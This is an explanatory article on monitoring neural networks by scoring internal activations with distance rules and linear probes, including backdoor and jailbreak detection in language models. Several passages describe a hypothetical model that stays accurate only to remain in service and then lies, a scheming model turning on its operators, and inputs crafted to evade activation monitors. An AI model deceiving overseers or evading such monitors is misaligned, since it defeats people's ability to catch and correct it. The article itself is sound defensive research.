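# Detecting anomalous activations in neural networks with distance rules and linear probes

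## Comparing a model's internal state with normal behaviour

Anomaly detection on activations monitors a neural network through the numbers it computes internally. An engineer records these numbers on examples of normal behaviour, and later checks whether a new input produces similar ones. Much of this checking uses two rules from classical statistics. A distance rule measures how far the new numbers lie from the normal examples. A linear discriminant, which machine-learning researchers usually treat as one kind of linear probe, measures where the new numbers fall along a single direction that separates normal examples from abnormal ones.

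Researchers have tried using such rules to detect faults in machines from their sound and errors in robots' movements. AI safety researchers hope to go further and detect when a language model reaches an acceptable-looking answer through a process its overseers would reject if they could see it.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so two activations can be near each other or far apart.

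Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for each token. Each layer computes an adjustment from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector for some token as it leaves layer $\ell$, then $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \delta_\ell$, where $\delta_\ell$ is the adjustment added by the next layer.

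A detector can use either the residual stream or the additions $\delta_\ell$ that each layer makes to it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that uses the additions at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, each addition is a list of 4,096 numbers. The residual stream also has 4,096 numbers per token, so a 100-token prompt produces 409,600 numbers at every layer.

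A large part of this approach's appeal is that nobody has to know what the individual activations represent. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's computations in human terms, is much harder. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) consider it intractable to reverse-engineer a large, complicated model completely. A detector only has to flag an unusual case, which people can then investigate with interpretability tools.

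### Why a correct output is not enough

An image classifier may label a picture "airplane" because it detects the features of an airplane or because it detects a small checkerboard pattern. An attacker can teach it the second response by slipping doctored pictures into the training data. The network then has a backdoor, and the checkerboard is its trigger. Keenan and colleagues use this example to show the limits of checking answers. If a picture with the checkerboard also contains an airplane, the label is right and the check finds no fault, yet the same mechanism would label a picture of a frog "airplane" if it contained the checkerboard.

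The research is motivated by concern that a model might reason deceptively of its own accord, but researchers cannot reliably obtain such a model to study. Much of the experimental work therefore uses backdoors. A backdoor is a second mechanism that researchers can plant in a model and switch on at will. Detectors that catch planted mechanisms may also catch ones that arise naturally in training, but Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a hope.

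### Record, summarise, score, compare

Detectors of this kind share a four-step procedure. *SentryVLA* (2026) applies it to a model that controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction.

1. **Record.** The engineers collect the model's internal states from successful runs.
2. **Summarise.** They fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. It consists of a mean, which gives the centre of the recorded states, and a covariance, which describes how widely the states spread in each direction and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. This summary is the normal profile.
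3. **Score.** Each new state receives a single number, its anomaly score. In SentryVLA this is the Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the centre that takes the spread into account.
4. **Compare.** A score above a threshold raises an alarm. If the engineers have only successful runs to go on, they can set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores from those runs. At the 99th percentile, about one normal state in a hundred would set off the alarm.

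The normal profile can also be a mixture of several Gaussians, or the stored examples themselves, in which case the score is a new activation's distance to its nearest neighbours. A linear probe fits the same scheme, but the engineer stores a direction and scores each activation by its position along it.

The right response to an alarm depends on the setting. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) consider training, where a developer could investigate a flagged example or discard it before the model learns from it.

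### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in anomalies back to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to deviate markedly from the others. They note that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as "markedly". Two images can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in a network's activation space, so the choice of space matters as much as the choice of distance measure.

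That definition covers the sample but not what the model does with it, which is what matters for the safety problem. The standard illustration of this problem comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model internally represents but does not report.

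ARC wants a method that tests whether the normal reason for a model's prediction still applies to a new input, a task called mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, suppose a model predicts what several cameras will show over the next hour in a vault that holds a diamond. In all the reference examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. On a new input, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but this time a robber could be about to swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The prediction is the same whether or not the swap happens. If it does, the image stays stable because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way, rather than because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms.

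A model can respond to an unusual input for ordinary reasons. For example, a new camera angle might give the model an input unlike any in its reference set, and the model might still handle it in the ordinary way. ARC points out that a model could also behave anomalously on an innocuous input. Similarly, a language model could write the same text for different reasons. A character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the model lacks the answer, or because the model is portraying someone who lacks it.

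ARC is more concerned about a model that predicts accurately throughout training only because accuracy keeps it in service, then gives deliberately false answers once people rely on it. If a detector flagged the first such answer, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough when a single failure, or even a temporary shutdown, would be catastrophic.

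Nobody has yet defined "the normal reason" precisely. Erik Jenner writes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's research programme and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". It adds that nobody has turned the hope for it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

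In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that the line between normal and abnormal reasons falls in a useful place. Suppose an AI is guarding a diamond, and none of the reference examples involved nanobots. If a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond and the AI builds its own swarm to protect it, the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so a detector would probably raise a false alarm. The researcher suspects that something as mundane as a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. A scheming model, which behaves well only as a means to gain power, raises the opposite worry. When it turns on its operators, it is arguably acting for the same reason as always, so on a broad reading of "the usual reason" a detector would have nothing to flag.

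Distance rules and probes avoid the definition and rely instead on an empirical hypothesis, stated by Johnston and colleagues, that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. This can fail because harmless novelty may push activations away from the normal profile, as the nanobots would, or because a harmful process may leave activations within it. Keenan and colleagues stress the second failure, citing earlier work in which adversaries crafted inputs that triggered harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns. Their own method does not use activations. It makes many small random changes to the network's weights and checks whether the loss (a measure of error) on the new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples. If the two do not move together, the trusted examples do not explain the output.

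### Which examples are available

The choice between a distance rule and a linear discriminant depends first on what data is available. An engineer who wants to catch a failure the first time it happens has only normal examples. Johnston and colleagues call this the online setting. In this setting, the engineer has to describe the normal examples and measure departures from them, which calls for a distance rule.

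In the offline setting, the detector also has access to unlabelled data, such as a log of recent use, in which an unknown share of the cases is anomalous. One method that Johnston and colleagues tested rescales this data so that normal data would have equal spread in every direction, then looks for a direction in which the unlabelled data spreads more than it should. Extra spread suggests a second group of cases, so the method gives weight to that direction when it scores each input. On average, their offline detectors did modestly better than their online ones. Salehi and colleagues describe a harder setting, common in the inspection of industrial products, where no clean set exists and the training data may already include defects. Methods for that setting rely on defects being rare.

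With labelled examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour, the task is ordinary supervised learning, and a linear discriminant is the natural starting point. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) makes the same distinction in its tests on machine noise, where the linear probe needs labelled data and the Mahalanobis distance needs only recordings of normal operation. Labels take work to collect, and relying on them can also cause a detector to miss new kinds of anomaly. The discriminant learns a direction that separates normal behaviour from the anomalies in the labelled data, and a new kind of anomaly may not lie in that direction.

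Some detectors fall between these situations. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector that works without abnormal examples but can use them as they become available. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes, as a comparison method, a Mahalanobis detector that takes its centre from safe examples alone but its covariance from the full training pool.

Both rules date from 1936. P. C. Mahalanobis devised his distance while studying how to compare skulls by their measurements, and Ronald Fisher's discriminant finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two known groups. Both rules can be applied to an activation by treating it as a long row of measurements.

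### Measuring how well a detector works

To test a detector, researchers run it on examples they already know to be normal or anomalous. The true-positive rate is the share of anomalies it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal examples it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose five normal inputs receive anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four anomalies receive 5, 6, 8 and 9.

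| Flag every score above | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 4.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 7.5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The anomaly scores higher in all but two of them, where the anomalies at 5 and 6 score below the normal input at 7, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

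Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for their weight-nudging method across several types of language-model backdoor, so it ranks at most about one pair in fifty in the wrong order. An AUROC alone is not enough to choose a threshold, or to tell whether any threshold is good enough for the job. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.90, but whoever runs it must either miss half the anomalies or flag one normal input in five.

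## Choosing which activations to record and which examples count as normal

In Llama-3-8B, a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 residual-stream vectors, one for each token at each of the model's 32 layers. A detector usually uses a small fraction of these, and if they are poorly chosen, it can miss an anomaly that is clear in the others. The engineer also has to choose which examples count as normal.

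### Layers

Different kinds of anomaly appear at different depths. Li, Zhu and colleagues showed this in *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three early language models with 12 layers each. They recorded the vector for every token in 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a Gaussian at each layer. They scored new sentences by how improbable their token vectors were, a score that rises with Mahalanobis distance.

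In RoBERTa, grammatical errors ("the boy eat the sandwich") raised the score from about layer 3. Mismatches of meaning ("the house eats the sandwich") mostly raised it only from layer 9, although one set did so as early as the grammatical errors. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one about a customer serving a waitress, did not stand out at any layer. On one set of implausible sentences, RoBERTa's word predictions favoured the sensible version 94% of the time, while the Gaussian did no better than chance. So a distance rule can miss a distinction that shows up in the model's predictions.

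Li and colleagues also found reasons to avoid the lowest and last layers. In the lowest layers, activations for rare words lay far from the centre, so a detector there would partly measure how rare the words are. Accuracy fell sharply in the last layer of all three models, probably because that layer specialises in the prediction task used in training.

The best layer to record also varies in newer models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, whose detector is called LCF, reports that jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) mostly stood out in early layers. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, stood out in middle layers, and backdoors usually stood out in later layers. In Llama-3-8B, the best single layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from layer 3 to layer 29, depending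 on the attack.

LCF therefore scores every layer and combines the scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, backdoor attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time against the combined score and 14.2% of the time against a detector that used only the third-from-last layer. On Gemma-2-9B, the single-layer detector did slightly better (0.1% versus 0.7%) because the signal consistently appeared in late layers. Combining layers raised the false-positive rate on both models by one to three percentage points.

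The main evidence on probes is about how well they work on new data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. A score of 1 means a probe ranks the answers perfectly by reliability, and 0 means its ranking is no better than random. On data similar to their training data, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 and last-layer probes 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the middle-layer probes scored 0.25 and the last-layer probes −0.05.

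Middle layers were also more robust to changes in the data in five of the six models that Stacey and colleagues checked; in the sixth, Qwen-2.5-3B, later layers did better. The probes in this comparison were small neural networks, but a linear probe on the middle layer, trained by gradient descent, was about as robust. Still, for short answers, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better guide than almost any probe once the data changed, and it needs no training.

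A probe can score well on ordinary tests even if its layer is a bad choice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. The probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every case backwards on negated statements, with an AUROC close to 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

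Nobody has established why late layers transfer badly. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that the best layer is earlier when new data differ more from the pretraining data, and it mentions two possible explanations from earlier research. Final layers may pull all examples of a class towards one point, or they may compress features that intermediate layers have already made separable. Most of that research used networks trained for a single task.

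An engineer with labelled anomalies can compare layers directly on examples kept out of the final test. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, selects its eight layers using jailbreaks that share no prompts or attack templates with the test set. With only normal examples, the engineer cannot measure which layer is best, so combining many layers is safer for a distance rule.

### Tokens and pooling

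In a model such as Llama, the vector for a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The last token of the prompt is therefore the first position that can reflect the whole prompt. A detector that uses this position, as LCF does, can stop the model before it writes anything. Waiting for the response takes longer but provides evidence about what the model is doing with the prompt.

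Stacey and colleagues compared several positions, using the same score as before. The right-hand column averages two tests on data unlike the training data.

| Activation given to the probe | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Average over response tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last response token | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Random response token | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.16 |
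| Average over prompt tokens | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Averaging activations over the response and using only the last response token perform almost equally well on familiar data, and differ only when the data change. The task favours response tokens because it concerns whether the response is correct. A detector for malicious prompts may lose much less performance by using the prompt alone.

Pooling can happen before or after scoring. For a linear probe the order makes no difference, because the average of the tokens' projections equals the projection of their average. For a distance it does. If $h_1, \dots, h_T$ are the token vectors, $\bar h$ is their average and $\mu$ is the centre of the normal profile, then

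$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t-\mu\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert \bar h-\mu\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert^2 .$$

Averaging the activations before scoring keeps only the first term on the right, so tokens that deviate in opposite directions can cancel out. The same identity holds for the squared Mahalanobis distance. Scoring each token first also shows which words caused the text to be flagged. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses per-token scores to draw heatmaps of the text.

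The token scores then have to be combined into one score for the whole input. Li and colleagues classified 83.0% of their sentence pairs correctly by summing the token scores and 77.3% by taking the maximum. Their paired sentences were nearly the same length. If input lengths varied, a sum would mostly measure length, so an average is the natural substitute.

Averaging over a long input can hide a short anomaly. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document are anomalous, they make up 0.2% of the average. Taking the highest score over any short window avoids this dilution, but a longer document has more windows that could score high by chance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations of several turns. With labelled data, a probe can instead learn how much weight to give each token, which is called attention pooling.

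### The residual stream, attention outputs and changes between layers

The residual stream is the usual choice because it contains everything that earlier layers have passed on, but this accumulation can hide a small change made by one layer. Recording only the change $\delta_\ell$ that each layer makes avoids this problem. In tests on Llama-3-8B, the LCF researchers compared 16 signals and found that these changes separated backdoored prompts from clean ones best, by 2.2 standard deviations on average. The alternatives they name include vector lengths and the model's output probabilities, but not the same distance applied to the residual stream, so the result does not show whether recording the changes works better than recording the residual stream.

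Another option is to record the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. This output is one of the terms the layer adds to the residual stream. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) compares classifiers trained on attention outputs with those trained on whole-layer outputs. Attention outputs gave better results at all four transformer layers listed, but some of the gaps in the middle layers were only about one percentage point, and the samples contained only a few hundred prompts.

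Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that both kinds of output separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts across eight models. When they skipped the parts of the network that looked most affected, skipping whole layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and skipping only attention blocked 61. This suggests that whole layers carry more of what makes a jailbreak work, but the test measured the effect of an intervention, not a detector's accuracy.

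The evidence for recording other activations instead of the residual stream is therefore weak. An engineer who records the residual stream at every layer can later compute each layer's change to it by subtraction, but has to record attention outputs separately.

### Coordinates with very large values

A few entries in a transformer's activations are far larger than the rest. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier findings that these entries occupy a few fixed coordinates, occur on particular tokens, and barely change from one input to the next. Setting them to zero severely damages the model, but replacing them with their average value does little harm.

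In Qwen3-4B, the affected token is consistently the first. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the token's vector suddenly grows at one layer, and the residual stream then carries the large values into later layers. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the growth to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

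These values can make up a large share of a plain distance. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50, while the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 2,500 of the average squared distance from the mean of 6,595, or 38%, even though it carries almost no information about the input.

A very large activation at the first token can make an average over tokens vary with prompt length. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 50 for a 20-token prompt and about 10 for a 100-token prompt. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this effect.

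The usual preprocessing is to centre and scale each coordinate:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over the normal examples. The engineer computes them once and applies the same values to every new input. LCF scales its changes between layers in this way, which gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary in normal use. Its developers found the clearest anomalies there. A coordinate with almost no variation can produce a huge score from a trivial movement, so a sensible implementation sets a minimum value for $\sigma_j$.

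### What the normal examples should contain

The normal set should vary in every harmless way that real inputs will. If it contains only short English questions, a long document or a question in Thai may look anomalous. The set should also vary in topic, writing style and difficulty. If it contains only easy questions, the detector has no examples of the model's normal activations on hard ones.

Differences in writing style may matter less than differences in setting. LCF's normal set of general instructions did not work for email or programming questions, and its developers had to collect new examples from each setting. In tests of probes on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that rewording the material in another style reduced accuracy far less than moving to another collection of texts. Li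 and colleagues saw a modest effect of genre, with their detector 84.0% accurate when the normal examples were fiction and 79.5% when they were transcribed speech.

Anomalies are more likely to fall inside a wider normal profile. One response is to describe the normal data with several Gaussians rather than one. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.0% with one Gaussian to at most 84.9% with eight.

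The number of normal examples needed depends on how many parameters the profile has. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, or roughly 15,000 token vectors of 768 numbers each. LCF uses 200 examples, but it estimates only a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate at each layer. Estimating a full covariance matrix for a layer with thousands of dimensions takes many more examples.

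### Undetected anomalies in the normal set

A few anomalies in the normal set do little to the mean but can inflate the covariance in exactly the direction that should give them away. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples are anomalies whose centre is offset by $\Delta$ from the normal centre $\mu$, and both groups have covariance $\Sigma$. The recorded profile then has

$$\text{mean } \mu+\varepsilon\Delta, \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

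If anomalies that lie 10 standard deviations from the centre along one direction make up 2% of the set of normal examples, the mean moves by only 0.2, but the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 2.96. A new anomaly of the same kind then scores 5.7 instead of 10. If such anomalies make up 10% of the set, the new one scores 2.8.

Making the anomalies more extreme hardly helps, because it also inflates the variance, an effect statisticians call masking. The score of a typical anomaly along this direction can never exceed $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which is 7 for 2% contamination and 3 for 10%.

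In the LCF experiments, two of the 56 backdoored models misbehaved even on prompts without the trigger, so supposedly clean prompts already produced the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. About 77% of attacks on those two models got through.

A common precaution is to fit the profile, inspect the highest-scoring examples, remove any real anomalies and fit it again. Masking limits how well this works, because anomalies included in the first fit can distort the profile and lower their own scores. Deleting the highest-scoring examples without inspecting them is worse, because it discards the rare but harmless cases that are most important to keep in the normal set.

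### Storing and renewing the profile

A Gaussian profile does not require anyone to keep the activations. The engineer can process them one at a time, storing only a count $n$, a running mean $m$ and a matrix $S$. For each new activation $x$,

$$m_n = m_{n-1}+\frac{x-m_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1}+(x-m_{n-1})(x-m_n)^{\top},$$

and the covariance at the end is $S_n/(n-1)$. Subtracting the mean at every step also prevents the very large coordinates from causing rounding errors.

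For a 4,096-dimensional layer, with four bytes per number, the storage comes to:

| What is stored | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,096 | 16 kB |
| Mean and one variance per coordinate | 8,192 | 33 kB |
| Full covariance | 16,777,216 | 67 MB |
| One million activations | 4,096,000,000 | 16.4 GB |

The covariance matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, which takes about 34 MB per layer. For all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, full matrices take about 2.1 GB and half matrices about 1.1 GB. The extra storage can be worthwhile, since Li and colleagues reached 83.0% accuracy with a full covariance matrix and 75.5% with variances alone. A nearest-neighbour detector needs the stored examples themselves, so it cannot replace them with a covariance matrix.

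The engineer needs a new profile after any change to the model's weights, because the same prompt will then produce different activations. A new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), a new group of users or a new task can also make a new profile necessary. A rising false-positive rate on inputs that people have checked is a sign that the profile is out of date. Updating it automatically from recent traffic is risky, because an attacker could introduce unusual inputs gradually until the detector classifies them as normal. An engineer who keeps the original prompts can later remove a bad example and record activations for the rest on a new version of the model.

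## Scoring by distance from normal examples

The simplest anomaly score is the straight-line distance from a new activation to the centre of the normal examples. If $h$ is the activation and $\mu$ is the centre, the Euclidean distance is

$$\lVert h-\mu\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\mu_j)^2}.$$

This rule needs only a mean, so an engineer can use it with very few examples. Its weakness is that it weights a deviation of a given length equally in every direction. Normal activations spread much further in some directions than in others, so a deviation that is common in one direction may be very rare in another.

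### From Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the normal data's own spread. The derivation starts from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal examples, which factors as $\Sigma = V\Lambda V^{\top}$. The columns $v_j$ of $V$ are the principal components, perpendicular directions along which the normal data are uncorrelated. The diagonal entries $\lambda_j$ of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them. The transformation

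$$w=\Lambda^{-1/2}V^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

moves the centre to the origin, rotates the axes onto the principal components, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Statisticians call this whitening. Afterwards the normal data have a variance of 1 in every direction, and an ordinary Euclidean distance makes sense. Squaring the length of $w$ gives

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)=\sum_j \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j},\qquad l_j=v_j^{\top}(h-\mu).$$

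The middle expression is the usual definition of the squared Mahalanobis distance. The sum on the right is often easier to think about. Each term is the squared coordinate along one principal component, divided by the variance along that component.

Suppose the normal activations are centred at (0, 0) and have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 9 and 0.25. The standard deviations are then 3 and 0.5.

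| Activation | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |

The two rules rank these activations in opposite orders. If the data are Gaussian, about a third of normal examples lie at least as far out along the first axis as (3, 0), but only about 3 in 1,000 lie as far out along the second axis as (0, 1.5). Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the sensible ranking here, with (0, 1.5) as the more anomalous activation.

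Scaling each coordinate separately would have been enough in that example, but it isn't enough when coordinates rise and fall together. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre, and neither has an unusual value in either coordinate. But the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and only 0.1 along the other diagonal, so the Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5. The second point doesn't fit the pattern that nearly all the normal examples follow. A profile that stores one variance per coordinate contains no information about that pattern, which is a likely reason Li and colleagues' detector lost accuracy when they dropped the full covariance matrix.

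For a Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals minus twice the log probability density, plus a constant, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by improbability. For normal data, each component adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so a typical normal activation in a 4,096-dimensional layer has a squared distance of about 4,096.

### A centre for each kind of normal input

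Normal behaviour often forms several clusters, and their overall mean can lie far from any normal example. Suppose a model handles two tasks whose activations, along some direction, cluster around −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new activation at 0 is 10 standard deviations from the centre of either cluster, but it receives the lowest possible anomaly score because it lies exactly at the overall mean.

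If the engineer knows which group each normal example belongs to, the remedy is to compute a centre for each group and score a new activation by its distance to the nearest one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set out this rule for image classifiers, where the groups are the classes the network was trained to recognise. With $N$ examples in all and centres $\mu_c$, they estimate one covariance matrix for all the groups,

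$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\;\sum_{i\in c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^{\top},$$

and the score is

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The shared covariance is computed from each example's deviation from its own group's centre, so the gaps between groups do not inflate it. In the two-task example, the shared standard deviation is 1, and the activation at 0 now lies 10 standard deviations from the nearest centre. A shared covariance also requires less data, since estimating a separate matrix for each group would require enough examples of every group.

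Lee and colleagues justified the shared covariance through a link with the softmax, the formula that most classifiers use to turn their last activation into class probabilities. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance and the classes are equally common, the log-probability of class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h+\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

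The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, as in a softmax. Lee and colleagues inferred from this that a trained classifier's activations might well be Gaussian within each class. The algebra does not prove this, because other distributions can also lead to a softmax.

A classifier's confidence is a poor anomaly score because comparing classes cancels the term that measures how far an activation lies from all of them. If two classes have means of −1 and 1, each with a variance of 1, the classifier assigns an activation at 10 to the second class with near certainty, because 10 is much closer to 1 than to −1. The distance rule gives the same activation a score of 9 standard deviations.

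In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. They compared their score with the network's highest class probability and with ODIN, an earlier detector that refines that probability. The table shows the share of anomalies each method caught when it flagged 5% of normal images.

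| Score | Anomalies caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With input nudging | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With all layers combined | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance did worse than ODIN, so the improvement depended on two additions, input nudging and combining layers. Input nudging changes every pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, which helped separate normal images from anomalies. It does not carry over directly to text, because a token cannot change by a small amount. Combining layers takes a weighted sum of the scores computed at each layer. The weights came from a logistic regression trained on validation examples, which requires abnormal examples as well as normal ones. However, Lee and colleagues report that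 they could tune the method using only the normal training data without losing performance.

The main result came from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, with pictures of scenes as anomalies. The method caught 90.9% of the anomalies, compared with 45.6% for ODIN. It also detected adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. It caught 95.8% of the images from one strong attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector.

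Adding a new group also takes little computation and doesn't require retraining the network. Lee and colleagues compute the group's mean and covariance, then average that covariance into the shared one with a weight of $1/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of existing groups. For a language model, the same update could add a newly permitted task to the normal profile.

According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), later work kept the distance measure but used only the features just before the classifier's output instead of combining layers. This is reasonable for a network trained to classify images, but the evidence on language models mostly favours middle layers or a combination of layers.

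### Subtracting a background distance

Anomalies that resemble the normal data are harder to catch, and the distance rule did much worse on them than on house numbers, which look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. The two datasets have the same style and contain similar kinds of object. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.749 with one centre per class and 0.529, barely better than chance, with a single centre for all the data.

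Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance. Let $M_c(h)$ be the squared distance to the centre of group $c$ under the shared covariance. Let $M_0(h)$ be the squared distance to the mean of all the normal data, using the covariance of all the data with the groups ignored. The score is

$$\min_c\big[M_c(h)-M_0(h)\big].$$

A squared distance is minus twice a log-density, up to a constant, so this amounts to a likelihood ratio. It compares how well the best-fitting group fits the activation with how well a general description of the normal data does. An input gets a high score if no group fits its activation better than the general description does.

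Ren and colleagues built a simulation that shows why the subtraction helps. It has 1,024 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two normal groups are centred at −1 and 1 along the first dimension, and the anomalies are centred at −3 and 3. The normal data and the anomalies have the same distribution in the other 1,023 dimensions.

An anomaly typically lies eight standard deviations from the nearest group along the first dimension, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, and this contribution varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times1023}\approx45$. Anomalies and normal inputs both have this noise, so a gap of 64 gives an AUROC of about 0.83. The simulation produced 0.831.

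Subtracting $M_0$ from $M_c$ removes the noise from the 1,023 uninformative dimensions, because the groups there have the same mean and spread as the data as a whole and so contribute almost equally to both distances. In the first dimension the two distances differ, because the background Gaussian has to be wide enough to cover both groups. An anomaly at 3 has a squared distance of 64 from its nearest group but only about 8.5 from the background mean, so most of its signal remains after the subtraction. The relative distance separated the simulated anomalies perfectly.

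The CIFAR-100 network behaved similarly. Anomalies stood out along the 120 principal components with the largest variance and looked normal along the rest, which still made up much of the total distance. Keeping only the leading components is another way to remove the noise. This gave an AUROC of up to 0.797 with 76 components, but finding the best number requires anomalies to test on. The relative distance did slightly better and has no such setting to tune.

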